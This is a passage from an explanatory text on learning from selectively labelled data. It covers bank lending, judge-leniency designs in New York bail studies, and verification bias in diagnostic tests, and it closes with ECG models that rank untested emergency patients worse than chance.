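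*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) works out the best policy for problems of this kind. When all applicants look alike, the bank should accept them as long as their estimated chance of repaying is above a threshold that rises as labels accumulate. At first it should make some loans on which it expects to lose money, because the outcomes will improve its later decisions. If there are several types of applicant, it should follow a separate policy of this kind for each. An earlier version, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020), found that a bank that values future profits as highly as present ones should never stop accepting applicants entirely. These policies work as intended only if the trial loans go to typical members of each type, because an officer who picks the most promising ones reintroduces the hidden selection.

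Researchers can't ethically collect some labels for a random sample. Doctors can offer a random sample of patients a harmless blood test, but they can't justify a biopsy for people with no sign of disease. A judge can't release defendants who seem dangerous just to find out whether they are. Even in lending, a loan that the borrower can't repay harms the borrower as well as the lender.

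## Evidence from decision-makers who differ in leniency

Many courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so the people a lenient judge releases can show how similar people detained by a stricter judge might have behaved.

In addition to random assignment, this kind of study requires that the choice of judge affect the outcome only through the decision itself, according to the guide *Leniency Designs* (2025). When both conditions hold, the judge is a selection instrument of the kind that Heckman's model needs.

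### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which tests a model on the people whom the most lenient judge released. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, 18 of whom fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 70, and 12 fail to return. To find out whether a model could beat the strict judge at the same release rate, a researcher would:

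1. Take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk, which leaves 70.
4. Count the failures among those 70 and divide by the whole caseload of 100.

If 10 of the 20 removed defendants failed to return, 8 failures remain. That is a failure rate of 8% of the whole caseload of 100, compared with 12% for the strict judge. Dividing by the whole caseload is fair to both because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date.

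The 8% uses only observed outcomes, but it depends on the lenient judge's decisions as well as the model's. The calculation keeps the ten people the lenient judge detained in jail, and the judge may have detained them for reasons the model can't see. Suppose the model would have released four of them and instead detained the next four on its list, one of whom failed to return. That leaves seven known failures and up to four unknown ones, for a rate of 7–11%. The model would still have a lower failure rate than the strict judge here, but it might not if it disagreed with the lenient judge about more people.

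Contraction can't evaluate a release rate above the most lenient judge's, which is 90% in this example. It also fails if the caseloads differ, for instance because the strict judge hears more serious charges. With only 100 cases each, the gap between 8% and 12% could easily be due to chance, and a judge with few cases may look lenient by luck. Even a reliable result is weak evidence of calibration, because halving every predicted probability would leave the ranking, and therefore the result, unchanged.

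### Bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear, which they call "crime" for short.

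In their main simulation, letting the model choose whom to release reduced crime by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people in jail by 41.9% with no more crime. But the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded features, which amounts to assuming MAR.

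Judges see things that the data leave out, such as a defendant's manner in court, so the researchers also tried the opposite extreme, assuming that everyone the judges had jailed would have failed to appear if released. The reduction in crime fell from 24.7% to 14.4%, and the reduction in jailing from 41.9% to 18.5%. Part of the gain remains because it comes from detaining people whom judges released, and their outcomes are known. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

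The researchers then grouped judges into fifths by leniency and used contraction. Stricter judges jail more people and so prevent some crime. Starting from the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, the model could prevent as much crime as the stricter judges while jailing only 48% as many additional people. If it jailed as many additional people as they did, it would prevent 76% more crime.

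As another check, the researchers trained a model to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded features, so its predictions could not depend on anything unrecorded. Decisions based on these predictions were better than the judges' actual decisions, which suggests that whatever else the judges responded to made their decisions worse on average.

These results do not show that the labels are MAR. Judges can have useful hidden information and still do worse than a model because they misjudge the recorded facts. The worst-case calculation is the most convincing part of the study, since there is a gain even under the assumption that the judges had perfect knowledge about everyone they jailed.

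A later study examined judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that judges who merely preferred to release more people would not look less accurate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, although they had additional information such as a defendant's mental health. The other 10% may have used that information well. If so, a model trained on the defendants they released would be subject to hidden selection, which the average judge seems not to introduce.

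### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction compares decisions, but calibrating a model requires knowing how often misconduct would occur if everyone were released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) estimated this rate for New York, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. The final sample contained 595,186 cases and 268 judges. The study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2022.

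A hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge would release nearly everyone. If the court assigned that judge a random share of cases, the misconduct rate among the people released would almost exactly match the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers plotted each real judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. People released by more lenient judges generally had higher misconduct rates. The researchers fitted a line or curve through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

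| Misconduct rate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Observed among released defendants | 27% | 33% |
| All defendants, straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| All defendants, quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| All defendants, local linear curve | 34.6% | 43.6% |

The local linear curve gives the most weight to judges close to the point being estimated. With that curve, a risk estimate based only on released defendants is too low by about 8 percentage points for white defendants and 10 for Black defendants. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, so the estimates imply that roughly 60% of detained white defendants and two-thirds of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The odds of misconduct are about four times as high for detained defendants as for released ones. Past arrests and other recorded facts could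 explain much of this difference, so it is not an estimate of the limit G from the sensitivity analysis, which applies to people with the same recorded features.

Arnold and colleagues checked the extrapolation by replacing actual misconduct with predictions based on recorded features, because they could calculate these predictions for detained defendants too. Extending the curves to 100% gave averages close to the true ones. The 95% confidence interval from the local linear curve contained the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed the one for white defendants. But the predictions contain no hidden information, so the check can't show that the curves extrapolate the hidden part of the risk correctly.

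Arnold and colleagues needed these rates to measure discrimination. Within the same court and period, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. After adjusting for the estimated difference in misconduct risk, they attributed 62% of the gap to discrimination using the local linear curve and 79% using either of the other two curves. An error in extrapolating the missing outcomes therefore also changes the estimate of discrimination.

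Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, used aggregated data from the same study without extending a curve. They calculated every misconduct rate under universal release that is consistent with random assignment and with judges affecting misconduct only through release. The resulting range for discrimination was only moderately wider than the spread of Arnold and colleagues' estimates, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The finding that judges discriminated therefore does not depend on the shape of a curve, but the exact amount of discrimination estimated does.

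### Training a classifier with several decision-makers

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the same variation to train a model. Let Z be the officer who handles an application. If assignment is random given x, they show that under one further condition

P(Y=1|x) = Cov(SY, Z|x) / Cov(S, Z|x)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and SY is 1 only for an approved applicant who defaults. With two officers, the formula divides the difference in their defaults by the difference in their approvals.

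In the loan example, the original officer approved 10% of applicants with a red flag and 90% of the others. Suppose the bank gives another 1,000 such applicants to a colleague who is more lenient in one of two ways.

| | Approved | Defaulted | Extra defaults / extra approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original officer | 660 | 60 | |
| Colleague approves 20% of flagged, 100% of others | 760 | 80 | 20/100 = 20% |
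| Colleague approves 50% of flagged, 90% of others | 780 | 120 | 60/120 = 50% |

The true default rate is 20%. The formula gives this rate when the colleague is 10 points more lenient with everyone, because the extra borrowers are then typical of all applicants. When the colleague is more lenient only with flagged applicants, the formula gives 50%, because the extra borrowers are much riskier than average.

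The further condition rules out the second case. At a given x, the effect of changing officers on the chance of approval must be uncorrelated with default risk across values of the hidden feature. This holds if x contains everything relevant to default, or if hidden information changes the chance of approval by the same number of percentage points for every officer. Chen and colleagues regard the condition as too strong for many real settings. A lender has particular reason to doubt it, since lenient officers usually differ from strict ones in how they treat doubtful applicants.

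Without the condition, comparing officers still narrows the range of possible default rates. The Manski bounds are 6% and 40% from the original officer's records, and 12% and 34% from those of the colleague in the last row. Because both officers received similar applicants, the rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 12% and 34%. Records from more officers can narrow the range further, but only in special cases to a single value.

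Chen and colleagues turn such a range into a training label and a weight. If the whole range lies below 50%, the label is "repay". If the range crosses 50%, the end further from 50% determines the label. A range of 30–80% gives the label "default" but a weight of only 0.2, because it extends 30 points above the midpoint and 20 below. A range of 12–34% gives the label "repay" and a weight of 0.76. Training on these weighted labels minimises the worst-case number of extra classification errors, so the model suits yes-or-no decisions but does not provide calibrated probabilities.

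Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten officers, assigned one to each loan at random, and let approval depend on a hidden variable made from the part of repayment that the recorded features did not predict. The method classified more loans correctly than a model trained only on labelled loans, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on the hidden variable. The version based on ranges did better than the exact formula even when the formula's condition held. Chen and colleagues suggest that the formula is unstable because it requires a ratio of estimated quantities. They built both the random assignment and the differences between officers into the experiment, so it shows what the method can do when a bank meets those requirements.

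### When every expert makes the same decision

Differences in leniency provide no information about people whom every decision-maker rejects. De-Arteaga and colleagues' method covers these people by filling in the outcome the experts evidently expected, but it works only if the experts are right.

Suppose every loan officer rejects all 200 applicants who have no credit history, and 30 of them would default if given loans. The method records 200 defaults, so the model learns a rate of 100% when the true rate is 15%. If the bank adds the same filled-in labels to its test data, the model will appear perfect for this group. Adding more officers doesn't help if they all learned the same rule.

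De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data can't rule this out. They suggest checking whether the cases with consistent decisions are unevenly distributed across demographic groups. An uneven distribution is a warning of shared bias, but it can also reflect real differences in risk between groups, and the check can miss a mistake that affects everyone.

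Usually only one expert decides each case, so the 2021 paper also presents a way to infer whether experts would agree. The researchers train a model to predict the experts' decisions and estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence a given prediction. If the model is confident and its prediction does not depend mainly on a few experts, they infer that the experts would agree. On the hotline data, using these inferred agreements improved precision for high-risk cases that the recorded outcome had missed. That outcome, placement outside the home, leaves out children who are in danger but stay with their families. The improvement therefore came partly from changing what the model predicts, and it does not show that call workers were right about the calls they dismissed.

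Another option is to ask experts for their best guess. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Nobody ever observes whether some of these patients could have recovered. The paper evaluates models on known outcomes where they exist and on expert guesses for the uncertain cases. Keeping the two groups separate at least shows how much of a model's apparent accuracy depends on guesses. But if doctors are generally too pessimistic about a kind of patient, a model with the same bias will still score well.

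### Judges who differ in skill

Many studies of lenient and strict judges assume monotonicity, which means that every more lenient judge would release anyone a stricter judge would release. Judges then agree on who is riskier and differ only in how much risk they accept. Kolesár and colleagues report that statistical tests often reject this assumption, and panels of judges who rule on the same case provide direct evidence against it. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows that judges who interpret evidence differently can violate even a weaker version, which requires the pattern to hold only on average.

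Contraction can overstate a model's performance when judges differ in skill. If the most lenient judge is also unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, those defendants stay in jail throughout the calculation, and the judge's skill is counted as the model's. Grouping many judges by leniency, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, averages out individual differences, but it doesn't help if lenient judges as a group are more skilled.

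Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation doesn't require monotonicity, but it does restrict how skill may vary with leniency. In a simple model from their paper, a judge with release rate κ and skill λ has a misconduct rate among released defendants of

μ + λ(κ − 1)/2

where μ is the rate for all defendants. At κ = 1 the second term disappears, because a judge who releases everyone has no use for skill. If μ is 40% and all judges have a skill of 0.4, a judge who releases 70% of defendants has a misconduct rate of 34% and one who releases 90% has a rate of 38%. A straight line through those points reaches the correct 40% at full release.

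Now suppose the more lenient judge has a skill of only 0.2. That judge's misconduct rate is 39%, and the line reaches 41.5%. If average skill changes steadily with leniency, the points lie on a quadratic curve, and fitting that curve would give the right answer. Random differences in skill unrelated to leniency add scatter but don't bend the line. The similar results from three kinds of curve in New York are therefore some reassurance, although judges with release rates near 100% could still behave in ways none of the curves captures.

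Another reply is to require less agreement among judges. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) allows skill to differ between judges with different recorded characteristics and requires consistency only among judges who share them. Kolesár and colleagues drop monotonicity altogether and prove that assuming it would not have narrowed their range for a policy of releasing everyone.

More modest policies are harder to evaluate. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota that makes the strictest 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Without a limit on how often judges disagree, the data don't restrict the misconduct rate of the extra people released, because the stricter judges might choose only defendants whom no judge currently releases, and nobody knows how those defendants would behave. To get a useful range, the researchers set a limit using data on panels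 of judges in São Paulo. The New York data can't show whether judges there disagree about as often as judges in Brazil.

### Whether assignment is really random

In New York, supervising judges set the courtroom rota, and defendants usually appear soon after arrest, so lawyers and police have little opportunity to choose a judge. But a Wednesday night shift in Brooklyn may bring different cases from a Monday morning shift in Manhattan, so Arnold and colleagues compared judges within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year.

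They also tested whether lenient judges received different kinds of defendants and found no significant imbalance overall (p = 0.300 for white defendants and 0.101 for Black defendants). The test can detect only differences in recorded features, but the rota is a separate reason to expect unrecorded features to balance too. Balance is less certain at a child maltreatment hotline, where, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, workers on night or weekend shifts may take very different calls. The design would not work at a bank that sends difficult applications to its most experienced officer.

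Estimating leniency can introduce bias if a judge's release rate includes the defendant under study, because the measure then partly reflects that defendant's own outcome. Arnold and colleagues leave out the defendant's own case when they check the assignment, and *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator that avoids the same bias when a study has many judges.

Random assignment also doesn't guarantee that judges affect misconduct only by releasing people. One judge may release a defendant without conditions while another demands bail money, which might make the defendant more likely to return to court. The same person would then behave differently under the two judges, and the researcher would mistake a difference in bail terms for a difference in whom they released. Arnold and colleagues consider this a small risk, because bail judges make only one decision in a case and two earlier studies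 found that the amount of bail had no separate effect on defendants' behaviour.

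## Evidence from patients who were never tested

Disease in an untested patient can still show up later, whereas a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date. If doctors missed a heart condition, for example, the patient may have a heart attack or die weeks later. Hospitals record such events whether or not the patient was tested, so researchers can train a model on tested patients and check whether the untested patients it puts at high risk come to harm more often. Balachandar and colleagues did this for breast cancer. The check is imperfect because a later event is only a substitute for the missing test result.

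### Estimating the missing test results

An older correction for verification bias, by Begg and Greenes, uses the results of patients who have them to fill in the missing ones. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies it to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them had the definitive test, angiography, which is an invasive procedure that shows whether the arteries have narrowed.

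| | Disease | No disease | No angiography | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among patients who had angiography, the scan was abnormal for 195 of the 200 with the disease (a sensitivity of 97.5%) and normal for 39 of the 271 without it (a specificity of 14.4%). The correction takes the disease rate among these patients for each scan result and applies it to everyone with that result, including those who never had angiography. The rate is 45.7% (195 of 427) after an abnormal scan and 11.4% (5 of 44) after a normal one, which gives about 650 cases among all patients with abnormal scans and 144 among all those with normal scans. Sensitivity falls to 81.9% (650 of 794), and specificity rises to 59.2%.

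This is a MAR method because it assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those sent for angiography are typical of the rest. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that the data at hand cannot show whether this assumption holds.

Doctors probably break this assumption when a scan is normal, since they have little reason to order angiography unless something else worries them. Zhou's extension of the method lets the analyst supply a selection ratio for each scan result, which is how many times as likely patients with the disease are to have angiography as those without it. Suppose the ratio were four for patients with a normal scan. The disease rate after a normal scan would then be 3.1% instead of 11.4%, and the sensitivity would be 94.3%. Nobody knows the true ratios, so the analyst enters a range for each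 and gets a range of answers.

Arifin and Yusof also fit an MNAR model to the same table and obtain a sensitivity of 71.2%, with a confidence interval of 62–80%. This is narrower than the 68–93% they report for the MAR correction, but there is good reason to distrust it. If angiography depends on both the scan and the disease, the model has six unknowns, but the table has only five independent numbers. The estimates also imply that almost exactly half of the 2,217 patients without angiography had the disease, which may just be the algorithm's starting guess, unchanged.

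Even where MAR holds, the correction can rest on very few people. If one of the five diseased patients with a normal scan had been healthy, the corrected sensitivity would have been 85.0%. Cronin and Vickers simulated 2,000 screening studies of 5,000 patients each. A tenth of the patients had the definitive test, and selection depended only on the screening result. The true AUC was 0.750, but the middle 95% of corrected AUCs ran from 0.577 to 0.860. A study of about 100 patients who all had the definitive test would have been as precise.

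### Which measures of performance go wrong

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated several ways of choosing which of 10,000 patients had labels, using a model that was perfectly calibrated by construction. The table shows how the model appeared to perform on the labelled patients. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

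| Who is more likely to have a label | AUC | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the true performance) | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Patients who are hard to classify | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Patients who are easy to classify | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| Patients without the disease, by a factor of 2 | 0.84 | 0.61 | Risks look too high |
| Patients with the disease, by a factor of 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Risks look too low |

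In the second and third rows, labelling depends only on the features, so the labels are MAR. In the last two rows, it depends only on the outcome. Corbin and colleagues conclude that the AUC remains reliable when selection is not at random. That holds for their simulation, but the AUC can also be unreliable when labelling depends on both the features and the outcome.

They then simulated what happens after a hospital starts using a model. They trained three models on Stanford records to predict whether a common laboratory test would come back abnormal, using 60,000 past orders for each test. In the simulation, the software advises doctors to skip a test when it can predict the result with confidence. When doctors follow this advice, the easy cases have no labels, so the model is evaluated on harder cases and appears to get worse. The AUC on the remaining tests was up to 20% too low, which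 could lead a hospital to withdraw a model that was working.

Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small share of the alerts at random. If the software withholds 5% of them, each result from a patient whose alert was withheld counts 20 times, while results from patients whose doctors saw an alert and ignored it are left out. The weighted estimate recovered the true AUC in every setting they tried, although it became noisier as the withheld share shrank. Getting random labels this way adds little burden, since the doctor only orders a test they had already planned. But it covers only patients whose doctors were about to order the test.

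### Using later harm to judge doctors' decisions

For patients whom doctors did not plan to test, researchers must rely on later outcomes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did so in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model on tested patients and used it to predict risk for everyone. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, who gained little from testing. They also failed to test some patients with high predicted risk, who went on to have cardiac events or die.

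If the doctors had known something reassuring about the high-risk patients they sent home, those patients should have done well. The later events are therefore evidence against the idea that doctors' hidden information explains the disagreement. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts on which staff tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer, which is similar to comparing lenient and strict judges, and the results supported the same conclusion.

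In that study, a model trained on tested patients, using inputs from the wider medical record, still identified untested people at risk. A model given only one kind of input, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), lacks far more of the information the doctor had.

### How a normal ECG comes to look dangerous

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, whose simulation gave the earlier example of a reversed ranking, divides a disease into a form that is visible on the ECG and one that is not. A patient with either form counts as positive.

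When an ECG trace looks normal, doctors test mainly because of other warning signs, such as symptoms or a blood result, and those signs often point to the form of the condition that doesn't show on the ECG. A model trained on only the ECG and the diagnosis therefore learns to associate normal traces with danger.

In the simulation, the invisible form affects 32% of patients, whatever their ECG shows. Among the others, the visible form affects between 5% and 35%, depending on the ECG. Other warning signs appear in 90% of patients with the invisible form and 10% of everyone else. Doctors test 90% of patients with those signs. Among patients without them, the share tested rises from 5% for the most normal ECGs to 90% for the most abnormal. These settings give the following disease rates.

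| | Invisible form | Visible form | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most normal ECG, tested | 74% | 1% | 75% |
| Most normal ECG, untested | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| Most abnormal ECG, tested or not | 32% | 24% | 56% |

Among tested patients, the invisible form is 42 percentage points more common with a normal ECG than with an abnormal one, and the visible form is 23 points less common. The first difference is larger, so the model ranks patients with a normal ECG as higher risk, which is correct for tested patients. Among untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG are at higher risk, and the model's AUC is 0.38.

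The researchers separately varied how closely testing followed the rule described above and what share of cases had the invisible form. When doctors tested patients at random, the model ranked untested patients about as well as a model trained on the visible form alone. The AUC fell below 0.5 when testing was a little over halfway between random and the rule. When testing followed the rule fully, the AUC fell below 0.5 once the invisible form made up roughly 35–40% of cases.

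Weighting tested patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the ECG, did not prevent the reversal, because patients with the same ECG got the same weight. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on the other warning signs, raised the AUC to 0.638 and improved the Brier score from 0.325 to 0.183.

### ECG models at a Boston hospital

The researchers looked for the same pattern in emergency patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the blood supply to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm it by cardiac catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. If they find a serious blockage, they may open it with a stent or bypass it surgically. Either treatment is called revascularisation.

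The data included 2,437 emergency visits followed by catheterisation within 10 days and 65,854 followed by neither catheterisation nor a stress test in that time. The researchers fine-tuned three large pretrained ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict revascularisation. For untested patients, they compared the predictions with major cardiac events and deaths over the next 30 days. The table gives the AUCs.

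| Model | Revascularisation, catheterised | Cardiac events, untested | Death, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

All three models ranked catheterised patients fairly well and untested patients worse than chance. For cardiac events, the confidence intervals lie below 0.5, although ST-MEM's does so only narrowly, with an upper limit of 0.495. When the researchers counted only events with raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, ST-MEM was close to guessing and the other two remained below chance. The models have different designs, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the result.

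A hospital that tested any of these models on its catheterised patients would have concluded that the model worked. If the hospital had then used the model to find people whom doctors had overlooked, it would have sent the wrong people for further tests.

### Training on different forms of the disease

To test whether the disease's visibility mattered, the researchers needed labels that distinguished its forms, so they used 17,958 ECGs from patients in Chongqing, China, who all had angiography afterwards. They trained a separate model for each diagnosis and applied the models unchanged to the Boston patients.

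Heart attacks that raise the ST segment of the ECG are visible on it by definition. An occlusion, a complete or nearly complete blockage of an artery, often leaves a recognisable pattern too. The ECG can be normal in heart attacks without ST elevation and in unstable angina, in which the blood supply to the heart muscle falls without detectable damage. The table gives the AUC of each model, first for its own diagnosis in Chongqing and then for cardiac events in Boston.

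| Trained to predict | Own diagnosis, Chongqing | Events, catheterised | Events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with ST elevation | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

Among untested patients in the lowest tenth of occlusion scores, 2.7% had a cardiac event, compared with 30.5% in the highest tenth. For the unstable angina model, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest. For the model of any acute coronary syndrome, the curve was U-shaped, with the most events at both ends. This model seems to have learned both real signs of a heart attack and the misleading link between normal traces and disease, which nearly cancelled each other out.

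This pattern fits the theory, but the unstable angina result also has a simpler explanation. About 15% of the Chongqing ECGs came from patients with a heart attack, and these were negative examples for the unstable angina model. A model can do well on such data by giving high scores to traces that show no sign of a heart attack. It would then rank patients backwards by their risk of later cardiac events in any population, whether or not doctors tested selectively.

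Two results support that explanation. Among patients in Chongqing, the population it came from, the unstable angina model had an AUC of 0.462 for acute coronary syndrome as a whole. It also ranked cardiac events backwards among catheterised patients in Boston, with an AUC of 0.402. Selective testing may account for the further drop to 0.310 among untested patients, but probably not for the whole reversal.

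Heart attacks without ST elevation don't fit the division well either. The paper groups them with unstable angina as conditions that the ECG may show less directly, but the model trained on them still had an AUC of 0.680.

### What later events can and cannot show

The three Boston models don't have the same problem with negative examples, because their target was revascularisation (treatment of a blocked artery). But the comparison between catheterised and untested patients changes the outcome as well as the population, because the researchers scored the models on predicting cardiac events or death instead.

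People can rank differently on those outcomes. Suppose 10% of one group of untested patients have missed coronary disease, compared with 5% of an older group. In both groups, a fifth of those with the disease have a cardiac event within 30 days. Another 1% of the first group and 10% of the older group have an event for other reasons, so the totals are about 3% and 11%. A model that correctly gives the first group a higher risk of coronary disease would look wrong if judged by later events.

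Other causes could matter a great deal in Boston. Of the untested visits, 12.7% were followed by a major cardiac event within 30 days and 4.6% by death, and nobody knows how many of these patients had a missed acute coronary syndrome. Doctors may also decide against catheterisation because a patient is too frail. Such patients often have abnormal ECGs and a high risk of dying, so they could help produce a reversed ranking even without a misleading link between normal ECGs and coronary disease.

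Treatment also affects later events. A stent may prevent the heart attack that would have confirmed a high prediction, so events among catheterised patients partly reflect how well the treatment worked. This may be one reason the occlusion model ranked events better among untested patients (0.709) than among catheterised ones (0.633). The problem is greater among coma patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* notes that treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a recovery, and that these decisions may rest on the same forecasts the model is supposed to improve. If doctors limit treatment because they expect a patient to die, the patient's death doesn't show that the forecast was correct.

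Medical researchers had a version of this problem when they used follow-up in place of a definitive test. De Groot and colleagues give the example of appendicitis, where a laboratory examination of the appendix detects even slight inflammation, whereas follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without surgery. The two methods define the disease differently, and follow-up might even give the more useful definition. If researchers mix the results of both methods, the accuracy figure they calculate doesn't match either definition.

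In a study of elbow injuries, researchers planned to X-ray patients who could not straighten the arm and to telephone the others after 7–10 days. But 181 patients who could straighten the arm were X-rayed anyway. De Groot and colleagues assumed that these 181 were typical of all patients who could straighten the arm, and recalculated the share of that group with no fracture on an X-ray. This share was lower than the published figure and below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture safely. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each way of checking for a fracture.

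Later outcomes can also be missing. Corbin and colleagues point out that a hospital may not know whether a patient who never returned is still alive, unless it links its records to a register of deaths.

The Boston results are strong evidence that these models should not be used to rank untested patients by their risk of harm, because the researchers measured harm. They are weaker evidence that the models rank untested patients backwards for coronary disease, and weaker still that selective testing was the main cause. They also can't show whether a predicted probability of coronary disease is too high or too low, because they give the rate of events within 30 days rather than the rate of disease.

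### Predicting only what the input can show

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* recommends choosing a prediction target that can be detected from the input. For an ECG model, that means predicting occlusion instead of acute coronary syndrome as a whole. Selection can distort the predicted probabilities less for such a target, because the warning signs doctors see outside the ECG add less to what it already shows. Unlike weighting, this approach doesn't require the developer to know how doctors choose whom to test. But the labels must distinguish the forms of the disease, and a hospital may record only whether the patient had a stent.

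In the simulation, a model trained on the visible form alone ranked untested patients as well as one trained with the true testing probabilities (AUC 0.638 for both). Its probabilities were less accurate for the disease as a whole (Brier score 0.214 against 0.183) because it left out the invisible form. For an untested patient with the most normal ECG, the true risk was 14%, of which the visible form accounted for only 5 percentage points. A doctor who took a low score as evidence that the patient was healthy would miss most of the disease in that group.

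Other studies have trained models to detect occlusion. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, describes one by Al-Zaiti and colleagues, who used data from 4,026 patients with chest pain. The model's AUC was 0.91 in patients held back from training and 0.87 at two other sites, where clinicians scored 0.80. Patients chosen for their symptoms are more like the people an emergency department has to assess than patients already sent for catheterisation are, but this selection still leaves out people who have a heart attack without chest pain.

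An ordinary reading of the ECG misses even some occlusions. *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction* found that 29.6% of patients with occlusions confirmed by angiography had an ECG classified as normal. That classification was coarse, and no expert looked for the subtler signs of an occlusion, some of which an AI model might detect. If some occlusions leave no sign on the ECG at all, a model trained on catheterised patients could still learn a weaker version of the same misleading link.

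The same choice arises in other fields, such as mammography. An early form of breast cancer often appears on a mammogram as tiny calcium deposits, but invasive lobular cancer may not appear at all, in which case doctors find it by other means. A model trained on every cancer confirmed by biopsy would learn from both kinds. Its developer could restrict the target to visible cancers, or give the model the other findings that led to the biopsy. The second option keeps the full disease as the target, but it works only if someone recorded those findings for untested patients too.

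A model that predicts a visible target with a high AUC still needs to be checked on untested patients. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* reports an AUC of at least 0.95 for occlusions and at least 0.87 for other heart attacks, using 540,372 emergency ECGs paired with catheterisation outcomes. The paper calls for randomised trials that measure patient outcomes. A trial that included patients whom doctors would not otherwise have tested could show whether acting on the model's predictions helps them.
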